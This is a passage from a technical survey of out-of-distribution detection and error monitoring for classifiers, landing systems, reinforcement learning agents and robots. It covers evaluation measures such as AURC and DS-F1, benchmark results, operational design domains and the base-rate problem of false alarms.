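| Errors | 880 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

The detector for new classes removes 50 errors and leaves 70. The detector for any shift removes 80 errors but also discards 120 correct answers, because the classifier got most of the shifted inputs right. Only the error monitor removes all 120 errors without losing a correct answer.

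Both positions on covariate shift have defenders because the better choice depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a mistake. The classifier is wrong on 20% of the shifted inputs, so refusing all of them is better when a refusal is less than 20% as bad as a mistake. This may be true for a hospital that can pass a difficult scan to a radiologist. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, accepting the shifted inputs is better, because a refusal annoys the user almost as much as a mistake.

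The break-even point depends on the classifier's accuracy under shift, which engineers often don't know. If the classifier got only 60 of the 150 shifted inputs right, refusing them all would be better whenever a refusal was less than 0.6 times as bad as an error. Strict rejection is therefore reasonable before anyone has tested the classifier on the new scanner, but wasteful if tests later show that the classifier works there.

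### Risk and coverage

AUROC for OOD detection does not depend on whether the classifier was right. A researcher can instead compute an AUROC for separating the classifier's errors from its correct answers. But some methods change the classifier as well as the score, so each method is tested on a different set of errors, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

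Suppose classifier A makes 5 errors on 100 images, and its score separates them from correct answers no better than chance, so its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. Classifier B makes the same 5 errors, which its score separates no better, and 10 more that its score ranks below every correct answer. Its AUROC is (5 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 15 = 0.83. B's AUROC is higher only because B makes 10 more errors that are easy to detect.

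Jaeger and colleagues recommend a measure from selective classification, the field that studies classifiers that may decline to answer. At each threshold τ, it uses two quantities:

risk(τ) = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

coverage(τ) = answers accepted / all inputs

A strict threshold gives low coverage and, if the score is good, low risk. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage. As the threshold is relaxed in steps from τ₀ to τ_T, the area is

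AURC = Σ_t [coverage(τ_t) − coverage(τ_{t−1})] × [risk(τ_t) + risk(τ_{t−1})] / 2

Classifier A has a risk of 5% at every coverage, so its AURC is 5.0%. Classifier B has a risk of 5/90 = 5.6% up to 90% coverage, rising to 15% at full coverage, and its AURC is 6.0%. A lower AURC is better, so A ranks first on this measure.

For the 1,000 inputs, the AURC is 12.0% with no detector, 7.5% with the new-class detector, 5.7% with the any-shift detector and 0.7% with the error monitor. Even the perfect error monitor has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the system has to accept all 120 errors. Some researchers therefore subtract the best AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy and call the remainder the excess AURC.

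Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified familiar images before computing AURC under new-class shift. If a detector accepts a familiar image that the classifier got wrong, the usual OOD test counts that as correct, but AURC counts it as an error. Keeping these images would therefore mix ordinary classification mistakes into a test about new classes.

AURC has since attracted criticism. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it puts too much weight on errors with high confidence. They replace the risk with a "generalized risk", the number of accepted errors divided by all inputs, including the rejected ones. The difference is visible with four answers, one of them wrong, ranked by confidence:

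| Rank of the wrong answer | Average risk over the four coverage levels | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 52% | 25% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% |

With the ordinary risk, moving the error from first to second place improves the average by 25 points, but moving it from third to fourth improves it by only 8. With the generalized risk, each move improves it by about 6 points. Traub and colleagues call the area under the generalized risk curve AUGRC. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, using AUGRC changed the rankings substantially on five of six datasets.

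Ordinary risk is the better measure for a patient who wants to know how likely a diagnosis is to be wrong, given that the system accepted it. Generalized risk is better for someone who compares systems and wants to know how often an undetected error will occur among all the patients who arrive.

### Measures that join detection and accuracy

Wang and colleagues proposed Outlier-Aware Accuracy to reconcile withstanding covariate shift with detecting it. AUROC on ImageNet-R measures only detection, so a system can get a perfect score by flagging paintings that its classifier would have labelled correctly.

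Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, object that joint measures usually assume one score per input. They use two, s_OOD for whether the input is familiar and s_ID for whether the predicted label is correct. The system accepts an answer only if both are high enough:

accept x if s_OOD(x) ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID(x) ≥ τ_ID

Every accepted OOD input counts as an error, as does every accepted ID input with the wrong label. Let TA be the number of correct answers accepted. Then

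precision = TA / all inputs accepted

recall = TA / all ID inputs

DS-F1 = max over (τ_OOD, τ_ID) of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"DS" stands for double scoring. The companion measure, DS-AURC, is a version of AURC for two thresholds. Its coverage u is the share of ID inputs accepted, and several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so it uses the pair with the lowest risk:

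DS-AURC = ∫₀¹ min { risk(τ_OOD, τ_ID) : coverage = u } du

These measures can disagree about the 1,000 inputs. If the shifted inputs count as ID, there are 950 ID inputs. The new-class detector accepts 950 inputs, of which 880 are answered correctly, so its F1 is 92.6%. The any-shift detector has a precision of 95% but a recall of only 760/950 = 80%, so its F1 is 86.9%, which is worse than the 90.3% with no detector. On AURC, the any-shift detector ranked ahead of both the new-class detector and no detector. F1 penalises its 120 lost answers more heavily than AURC does, so the choice of measure determines how heavily refusals are penalised.

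The main comparison in this work pairs the maximum softmax probability as s_ID with many detectors as s_OOD. With ImageNet-1K as ID, softmax alone gave an AURC of 24.1% for near-OOD images and 9.8% for far-OOD images. Adding a Mahalanobis score reduced these to 22.6% and 7.7%. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the best second score reduced AURC from 20.3% to 19.6% for near-OOD images and from 36.8% to 31.3% for far-OOD images. In both cases, the second score helped more with the far-OOD images, which differ most from the training data.

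Some of the gain is guaranteed, because both measures search for the best thresholds on the test set itself. A system with two thresholds can always set one so low that it has no effect, so with thresholds chosen this way it can't do worse than a system with one score.

Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 and applying them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. The F1 score was 24.4% for softmax alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for the two together. With thresholds chosen on the test set, the figures were 27.2%, 30.3% and 31.9%. Combining them still gave the highest F1, but in the fairer test it beat ReAct alone by only about one point, and choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD data lowered F1 by about 3 to 6 points.

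The OOD images in their experiments all come from new classes, and the ID images come from the standard test sets. The experiments therefore don't cover the 150 shifted inputs in the example, which are the ones the positions differ on.

### The softmax baseline under different shifts

Jaeger and colleagues had already compared scores from several fields on a broader range of inputs. For their benchmark, FD-Shifts, they trained classifiers on six datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs from wildlife cameras and microscope images of tissue. They tested the classifiers on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes both similar to and very different from the known ones. They wanted to know which score left the fewest errors undetected on each kind of image.

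No published method beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The baseline, or a version of it that averages 50 runs of the network with random units switched off, was best or close to best on ordinary images and under every covariate shift. Methods designed to predict errors did not generalise well beyond the datasets their developers had used.

The table compares the plain softmax score with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURCs, so lower is better.

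| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax on two of the three new-class tests, but its risk was more than twice as high on new varieties of known classes. A classifier often labels a new variety correctly, so rejecting it for looking unusual often discards a correct answer. This fits the earlier finding by Li, Lu and colleagues that distance in feature space is not the same as the chance of error.

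Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods lead on far new classes but lose their advantage on near ones. In their transformer results, however, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest AURC on three of the four near tests. On the fourth, the wildlife cameras, it did much worse than softmax, with an AURC of 36.0% against 26.7%.

The benchmark also supports their case for AURC. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, had a better AUROC for detecting errors than the averaged softmax score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score had a lower AURC on both datasets (6.7% against 7.3% on CIFAR-100).

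They found that rounding makes some earlier comparisons doubtful. When a classifier is very confident, its top probability is rounded to exactly 1, so answers with slightly different scores become tied. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to about 82% of CIFAR-10 images on the transformer, and softmax separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A new method that beat a 32-bit softmax baseline on such a network may have done so only because of the rounding.

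These experiments used a limited set of methods from 2022 and earlier. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran a larger comparison of 19 existing scores, using networks trained on ImageNet and many kinds of covariate shift. Three of the scores had the following average AUROCs for separating errors from correct answers:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
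| Maximum softmax | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |

On the first network, Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing. The maximum logit also did worse than softmax on all three networks, although it is better at finding new classes in many benchmarks. Softmax beat both methods on each network under AUGRC too, so the result does not depend on the measure that Traub and colleagues criticise.

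Shin and Kim argue that the failures occur because most feature-based scores measure how well an input fits the known classes, which the softmax score already reflects. Their method, CANARY, instead uses the part of the features left after removing the main directions of variation. It measures how far this remainder lies from the remainders of training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with the softmax score. They set the weight between the two on ordinary validation images, so they needed no shifted examples.

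CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, measured by excess AURC. The gains were modest, with average AUROC rising from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4. All these tests use known classes, so they show that the method helps find errors under covariate shift but not how it handles new classes such as foxes. Shin and Kim also acknowledge that it cannot catch a confident error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class, such as a cat whose features match those of an ordinary dog.

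### Labels and luck

Guérin and colleagues argue, in effect, that the definition of out-of-model-scope detection is for testing monitors. It can't be applied at run time, when nobody knows which answers are wrong, but a researcher with a labelled test set can run the classifier, mark its errors and count how many the monitor catches without giving the monitor the labels.

This answers the objection only for inputs that resemble the test set. If a researcher tests the monitor only on cats and dogs, its recall for errors doesn't measure how well it catches errors on foxes. An OOD detector has the same weakness, but its developer has a reason to look for inputs like foxes. Jaeger and colleagues ask for tests on a wide range of shifts partly for this reason.

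They also tried to guarantee a limit on risk for new images. They used labelled validation images to choose a threshold that should keep the risk below 15% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The method worked well on fresh images from the same source, but the risk began to exceed the limit when they corrupted the images.

The correct label can also be uncertain. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photograph of a dog that is almost completely white from overexposure still shows a dog, and use this example to argue that the boundary of a distribution is unclear. The model's scope is also unclear for this photograph because scope depends on the correct label, so their definition is precise only where people agree on the label.

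A classifier can also be correct by luck. Suppose the camera's lens cap stays on and the classifier receives 100 black images, half taken in front of cats and half in front of dogs, and labels them all "cat". By the definition, the 50 taken in front of cats are within the model's scope, and a perfect monitor should accept them. But all 100 images are identical, so no monitor could accept those 50 and reject the rest. A sensible engineer would reject all 100, as an OOD detector probably would.

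For a classifier with two classes, a perfect error monitor would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because whenever the monitor rejected an ordinary cat or dog photograph, switching the label would give the right answer. The bottom row of the table for the 1,000-input example is therefore a limit that no real monitor is likely to reach. The rows for new classes and for any shift also describe perfect detectors, but detecting new classes or shift does not require solving the original classification problem.

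A more realistic target is the probability of an error, given everything the monitor can observe. Each black image has a 50% chance of a wrong answer, so an engineer who will accept at most a 10% chance rejects them all, including those the classifier happened to get right. Risk–coverage curves suit this target. If a score gives all the black images the same value, its risk on them is 50%, and lucky answers average out over many inputs.

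A classifier can do well in testing and still use the wrong evidence. The earlier classifier that looked only at the background is usually right until the cats and dogs swap backgrounds, so a monitor tested before the swap will accept nearly all its answers. The monitor may still accept them after the swap, because the classifier is just as confident and each photograph on its own shows a familiar animal in a familiar setting.

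## Which safety question each formulation answers

A detector's alarm is useful only if somebody knows how to respond, and the right response depends on what the detector looks for. A smudged lens needs cleaning, while a picture of a fox given to the cat-and-dog classifier needs human review or a new label.

| Formulation | Question | What an alarm justifies | Danger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
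| Outlier detection | Is my data contaminated? | Inspecting, relabelling or removing the item before training | Contamination so common that it looks normal, and anything that arrives later |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Has the sensor or the product changed? | Cleaning the sensor or pulling the product | A clear picture of a new kind of thing |
| Novelty detection, open-set recognition and semantic OOD detection | Is this a kind of thing the system has no answer for? | Withholding the answer, asking a person, perhaps adding a class | Mistakes on known classes |
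| Batch testing | Has the world changed, so that validation no longer holds? | Labelling a fresh sample and validating again | A single dangerous input |
| Error monitoring | Is this output wrong? | Discarding the output and using a fallback | Kinds of error absent from the monitor's tests |

Contaminated data also weakens detectors built from it later. Hodge and colleagues describe a test of 20 OOD detectors in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced performance, by amounts that were hard to predict. Outlier detection can find some of these mistakes, but not one that most of the data shares. For example, if a damaged lens leaves the same scratch on every photograph, an outlier detector will treat the scratch as normal.

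A sensor fault can also produce readings within the normal range. One of Hodge and colleagues' examples is a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a thermometer reports 30°C on a hot day and the system reads it as 30°F, the recorded temperature is just below freezing. In a place with cold winters, a detector that checks only the reading will accept it, and the error would be apparent only from the date.

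A self-driving car may need to respond differently to a blurred road sign and a sign of unknown design. It can look again at the blurred sign as it gets closer, but a closer look doesn't help if the car has no label for the sign.

Batch testing is useful when an owner takes a car built for American roads to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. Each photograph may look normal on its own, but the test results from American roads may no longer predict how well the car will perform.

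An error monitor usually checks one component, and a component's errors are not always the system's errors. If a sign reader misses a speed limit that the car already has from its map, the mistake is harmless. But the car may brake hard on a motorway because the reader correctly read a sign meant for a side road. Hodge and colleagues observe that most OOD research does not follow a component's effects through the rest of the system.

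### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which developers claim a system is safe, such as a type of road, a maximum wind speed and a maximum amount of rain. The safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, applies only inside the ODD.

The operational design domain (ODD) that developers choose often differs from the training distribution, which depends on the data they managed to collect. Suppose the developers of a traffic-sign reader approve it for European roads by day and night, but not in snow. Nearly all their training images show daytime scenes, and some come from test drives in the snow.

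| Input | Inside the ODD? | Familiar from training? |
|---|---|---|
| European sign by day | Yes | Yes |
| European sign at night | Yes | No |
| European sign in snow | No | Yes |
| Chinese sign | No | No |

A detector that compares inputs with the training data would flag the sign at night and accept the one in snow. The night image shows a gap in the data, which the developers should fill because they have promised that the system works at night. The sign reader may well be right in snow, but nobody has argued that it is safe to rely on it there. A simple weather sensor could prevent its use in snow better than an OOD detector could.

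A car's operational design domain (ODD) specifies which conditions may occur, not how often they occur. If cyclists are twice as common in a city as in the training data, a batch test may raise an alarm even though the car is still within its ODD.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap inside the ODD. In one, the training set has too few examples, such as a sign that appears in only a handful of images. In the other, the data is adequate but the model did not learn from it, for example because of poorly chosen training settings. A distance-based detector might flag the rare sign, but it would probably accept a sign the model failed to learn, because the training set contains plenty of similar pictures. An error monitor is meant to catch that second failure. If a car is meant to drive itself anywhere, its ODD is the whole world, so every failure of coverage is one of these gaps.

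Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat "in-distribution" as "safe" and "out-of-distribution" as "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar scene safely, and a system that is right 99% of the time can still be dangerous. They recommend setting a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a stated detection rate, and planning a response to each alarm, which may be to call an operator or switch to a slower fallback mode. If the environment has changed permanently, the developers may have to retrain both the model and the detector and revise the safety case.

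### Monitoring a landing system in three places

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists three things to monitor in a machine learning system on an aircraft: its input, its output and its "situation representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) interprets the last as the features that a neural network computes between input and output, and presents a monitor for them.

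The network predicts where the four corners of the runway lie in a photograph taken during an approach. The landing system would then calculate the aircraft's position from those corners. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

An input monitor could check that the weather is within the operational design domain (ODD). An output monitor could check that the four predicted corners form a plausible runway, or that several networks agree. Valentin and colleagues want to catch images that pass both checks even though the network has not found the features it needs.

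The network divides an image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues approximated each patch's numbers as a combination of up to eight "atoms" from a learned list of 512. Some atoms respond to runway markings or the edge of the tarmac, while others respond to the look of a particular image source.

To separate the two kinds of atom, they compared activity across their four image sources (two simulators and two collections of satellite imagery). For each atom, they calculated how often it was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. An atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches gets 0.14, while one active in 20% of patches from a single source and none elsewhere gets 1.73. They called the half of the atoms with the lowest values "contentful" and the rest "stylistic".

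When the network placed the corners, about 82% of its reliance was on contentful atoms. This is encouraging, but splitting at the median makes half the atoms contentful whatever they respond to. Valentin and colleagues also acknowledge that if all four sources show clear skies, an atom for clear skies would count as contentful. A second network, trained without pretraining, relied on contentful atoms almost as much (80%), although its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

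The monitor estimates the probability that the network has found enough of the runway:

p = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With no active atoms, the probability is at most 50%, and each active atom can only raise it. Most of the weights became zero during training. One version of the monitor used only 34 atoms, 78% of them contentful, and reached an AUROC of 0.96.

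The test was artificial because the positive images were crops that contained the runway, and the negative ones were crops of the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor was also trained on both kinds of crop, unlike a detector for problems absent from its training data. The result does not show what happens when fog hides half the runway. An AUROC of 0.96 is also far from enough on its own when the target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a monitor like this could only be one layer among several.

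Mahalanobis distance also uses a network's internal features, so monitoring them is not entirely new. The advantage of the atoms is that an engineer can see which ones are missing when the monitor raises an alarm.

Valentin and colleagues (2026) call an image "out-of-model-scope" if the network's features do not contain the content it relies on. Guérin and colleagues (2022) had used the term for an input on which the model is wrong. A clear photograph may activate all the right features and still produce a corner ten pixels from its true position. That photograph is in scope under the 2026 definition but out of scope under the 2022 one. The 2022 definition also requires an engineer to decide how many pixels of error count as wrong. The median error is 1.9 pixels, so with a two-pixel limit, nearly half the test images might be out of scope.

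### Policies that should stop or ask for help

The landing network gives one answer per image, while a robot or a game-playing agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it currently observes. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns its policy by trial and error, using rewards.

Policies often fail for reasons other than a new class. A warehouse robot may slide when it brakes on a newly waxed floor, even though the shelves, boxes and people all look familiar. It can, however, drive around an unknown kind of box in the aisle without knowing what it is.

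*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) adapts Yang and colleagues' framework to RL, which has no label space. A "sensory" anomaly changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A "semantic" anomaly changes P(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses the same division and gives changes in wind or gravity as examples of semantic anomalies.

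"Semantic" therefore has a different meaning here. If the state and action are the input and the next state is the label, a change in gravity is a change in P(Y|X), which Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call concept shift. The waxed floor is a semantic shift in this sense, although nothing in the warehouse belongs to a new class.

Goals can also change. In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) compare two tasks for a simulated humanoid, standing and walking, with the same physics but different rewards. They trained a policy for each task and a diffusion model on the resulting data. A score based on the model easily separated the two sets of data. They also note that two policies trained separately on the same task can produce different data, so what counts as in-distribution is less clear in RL than in vision.

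The test compares policies that had each learned their own goal. A robot in use may have a fixed policy while its owner's goal changes. If the owner now wants the humanoid to stand but it keeps walking, its states and actions still look like its training data. A detector given only those cannot detect the change, which would show up only in the rewards or in feedback from the owner.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

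An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the effects of a small fault can grow. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem. Its demonstration uses LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land, with one trained policy that plays the game well, eight detectors and nine faults. The detectors learned from 30 normal flights. Each fault was tested on 20 flights and began at step 166 of up to 500.

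The table shows the best of the eight detectors for each fault by AUROC. The false alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses each detector's own alarm threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
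| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Engine control sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
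| Sensor readings arrive late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The time-series detector summarises recent readings with statistics such as their variance and slope. The density detector measures how common a state was in normal flights. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the prediction error.

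The first four faults produce readings that are unusual in themselves or in how they vary, and at least one detector found each fault almost perfectly. Late readings are harder to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier. In the last fault, the physics changes only on some steps. The best detector for this fault was only somewhat better than guessing, and it never raised an alarm in any of the 20 flights.

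The dynamics model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it gave any normal validation data, so it rarely raised false alarms but often raised real ones late. The time-series detector averaged 0.839 and took 49 steps. When all movements were scaled up, its AUROC was close to the dynamics model's (0.899 against 0.927), and it raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. For an agent that should stop in time, the time-series detector looks more useful, despite its lower average AUROC.

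Mittag and colleagues also found that evaluations of such detectors can be misleading, because the end of a landing looks different from the beginning and a score can change over a flight without any fault. One detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when they compared steps before and after the fault. It still had an AUROC of 0.81 on normal flights with an imaginary fault at step 166. When they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal flight, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

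Mittag and colleagues present the experiment, which covers one simple game and one policy, as a demonstration. They added the sensor faults to recorded flights, so the policy never acted on the false readings. With a real delay, the lander would steer using old information. This might make the fault more dangerous, but also easier to detect, because the flight itself would become abnormal.

### Faults that last

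Nasvytis and colleagues studied another weakness of detectors that look at one step at a time. A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in every frame, but most benchmarks add noise that is independent at each step. They kept the amount of noise constant and changed only whether each step's noise depended on earlier steps.

In the simplest setting, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, the same as guessing. Their own detector, DEXTER, uses statistics from a window of ten steps and scored 0.83 to 0.89. The dynamics model did better on severe, sudden faults in a pole-balancing task, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 against DEXTER's 0.55 to 0.71. They suggest using both detectors.

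They also replaced the fixed batch with a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

A_t is the anomaly score at step t, and Ā is its average on normal data. The system raises an alarm when the running sum S_t exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and a fault keeps the score 0.5 above average, the alarm comes after about 20 steps, while a single spike of 5 does not trigger it. Unlike a batch test, the method does not have to wait for a batch to fill. With this rule, DEXTER detected the correlated noise after 20 to 28 steps on average. The dynamics model with the same rule did not detect it within a 200-step episode.

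### An unfamiliar scene is not a failed task

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) defines a relevant shift by its effect on the robot's performance, because knowing that conditions have changed does not tell an operator whether the robot will fail. In one test, the conditions changed in a way that did not affect the task. The softmax and maximum-logit scores raised alarms, while the task-driven detector did so only 0.1% of the time.

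*VLA-Scope* (2026) also separates the two questions for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It uses one set of classifiers to detect unusual inputs and identify which of seven known kinds of change occurred, and a separate predictor to estimate whether the robot will fail. The classifiers need labelled examples of each kind of change, so they cannot identify kinds outside those seven.

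*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis score on the model's last layer with a second detector, and reports that the two catch different failures. Neither detector needs examples of failed tasks. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), also learns only from successful runs. It checks whether the robot's planned actions are consistent over time, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether a video shows progress on the task. The second check can catch a robot that moves smoothly and consistently but makes no progress.

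A failure detector can itself face out-of-distribution inputs. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated only on the original conditions may warn late or miss failures after the scene or instructions change. The paper proposes training and calibrating the detector with deliberately altered scenes and instructions.

In driving, a warning may leave little time to act. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, score how unfamiliar a traffic scene is by having a model predict the second half of a vehicle's recorded movement from the first half. On a dataset whose test scenes included new cities and new weather, they raised the AUROC from 56.8% to 71.0%. In a highway simulator, the same kind of score predicted a learned driving policy's collisions one second ahead better than related methods did. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in that second. An automatic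 brake might be able to use the warning, but a driver who was not already paying attention probably could not.

When there is more time, an agent can ask for help. *YRC-Bench* (2025) tests agents that can hand control to an expert in unfamiliar environments and later take it back. Agents lose reward for using the expert, so one that always asks does badly. Taking control back matters because many shifts are temporary. For example, a warehouse robot that stops when the lights fail should resume work when they come back on.

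### One real alarm in 626

Whether a person can usefully take over also depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, as in the first section's example of rare OOD inputs, but only 10 belong to a new class. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags 8 of the 10 new ones.

- It rejects 5% of the 99,990 familiar inputs, or about 5,000.
- It raises about 5,008 alarms in total.
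- Eight are real, or one in about 626.

People tend to overlook how rare the event is when they judge such a detector. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on automated damage inspection, calls this the base rate fallacy and warns that it is especially common when machine learning models look for rare events. For example, a detector that catches 80% of new objects and accepts 95% of familiar ones sounds good, but even if both figures are correct, they don't show how rare new objects are.

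If each alarm takes a person 30 seconds to check, the 5,008 alarms take about 42 hours. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.8% of the time and would miss all eight real cases. A person who sees hundreds of false alarms in a row may start doing the same, so the detector and the person together could have a much lower detection rate than the detector alone.

The 80% catch rate may also be too high. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) cites false positive rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark, where a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm. If the rate were 60% at this threshold, the detector would catch four of the ten new inputs, and about one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

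A stricter alarm threshold reduces the workload but misses more new inputs. To make one alarm in ten real while catching eight of the ten new inputs, the detector could raise only 72 false alarms, and so would have to accept 99.93% of familiar inputs. If the scores of familiar and new inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, the original detector would catch only two or three of the ten at that threshold. Its AUROC would be about 0.96, the same as the landing monitor's, whereas catching eight would require an AUROC of about 0.998.

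A second check can help more. Suppose a slower model re-examines each alarm and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About seven real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so roughly one in eight is real. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. If an unusual example of a familiar class, such as an odd-looking cat, fools both models, the second check removes fewer false alarms.

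At the first threshold, finding each real case requires about 626 checks, so reviewing alarms is worthwhile only if missing a case is more than 626 times as bad as checking one alarm. *Taming False Positives* proposes having a person label selected inputs and adapting the threshold to those labels, with a guaranteed limit on the share of OOD inputs accepted. The threshold adapts slowly when new classes are rare, because 5,000 reviews produce only eight examples to learn from.

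If an alarm triggers an automatic response instead, the disruption and risk of that response matter rather than the reviewer's time. Slowing down 5,000 times for eight real cases may be acceptable for a warehouse robot, but a car that parks at the roadside 5,000 times without need would create new dangers.

False alarms are a bigger problem for policies because they receive a new observation at every step. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, a normal flight of 500 steps produces about 25 false alarms. If the steps were independent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.002% for only 1% of flights to have a false alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore set their running total to raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, not 1% of steps. The need to avoid false alarms also helps explain why Mittag and colleagues' dynamics model, with its very cautious threshold, reacted so slowly.

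The number of alarms can show when the base rate has changed. With no new inputs, the detector would raise about 5,000 alarms per 100,000 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 69 if the inputs are independent. Ten new inputs would add about eight alarms, too few to notice in the total. If a supplier introduced a new product and 1,000 of the inputs belonged to a new class, the total would rise to about 5,750, almost 11 standard deviations above normal. About one alarm in seven would then be real, and a person who had learned to ignore the alarms would have good reason to check them again.
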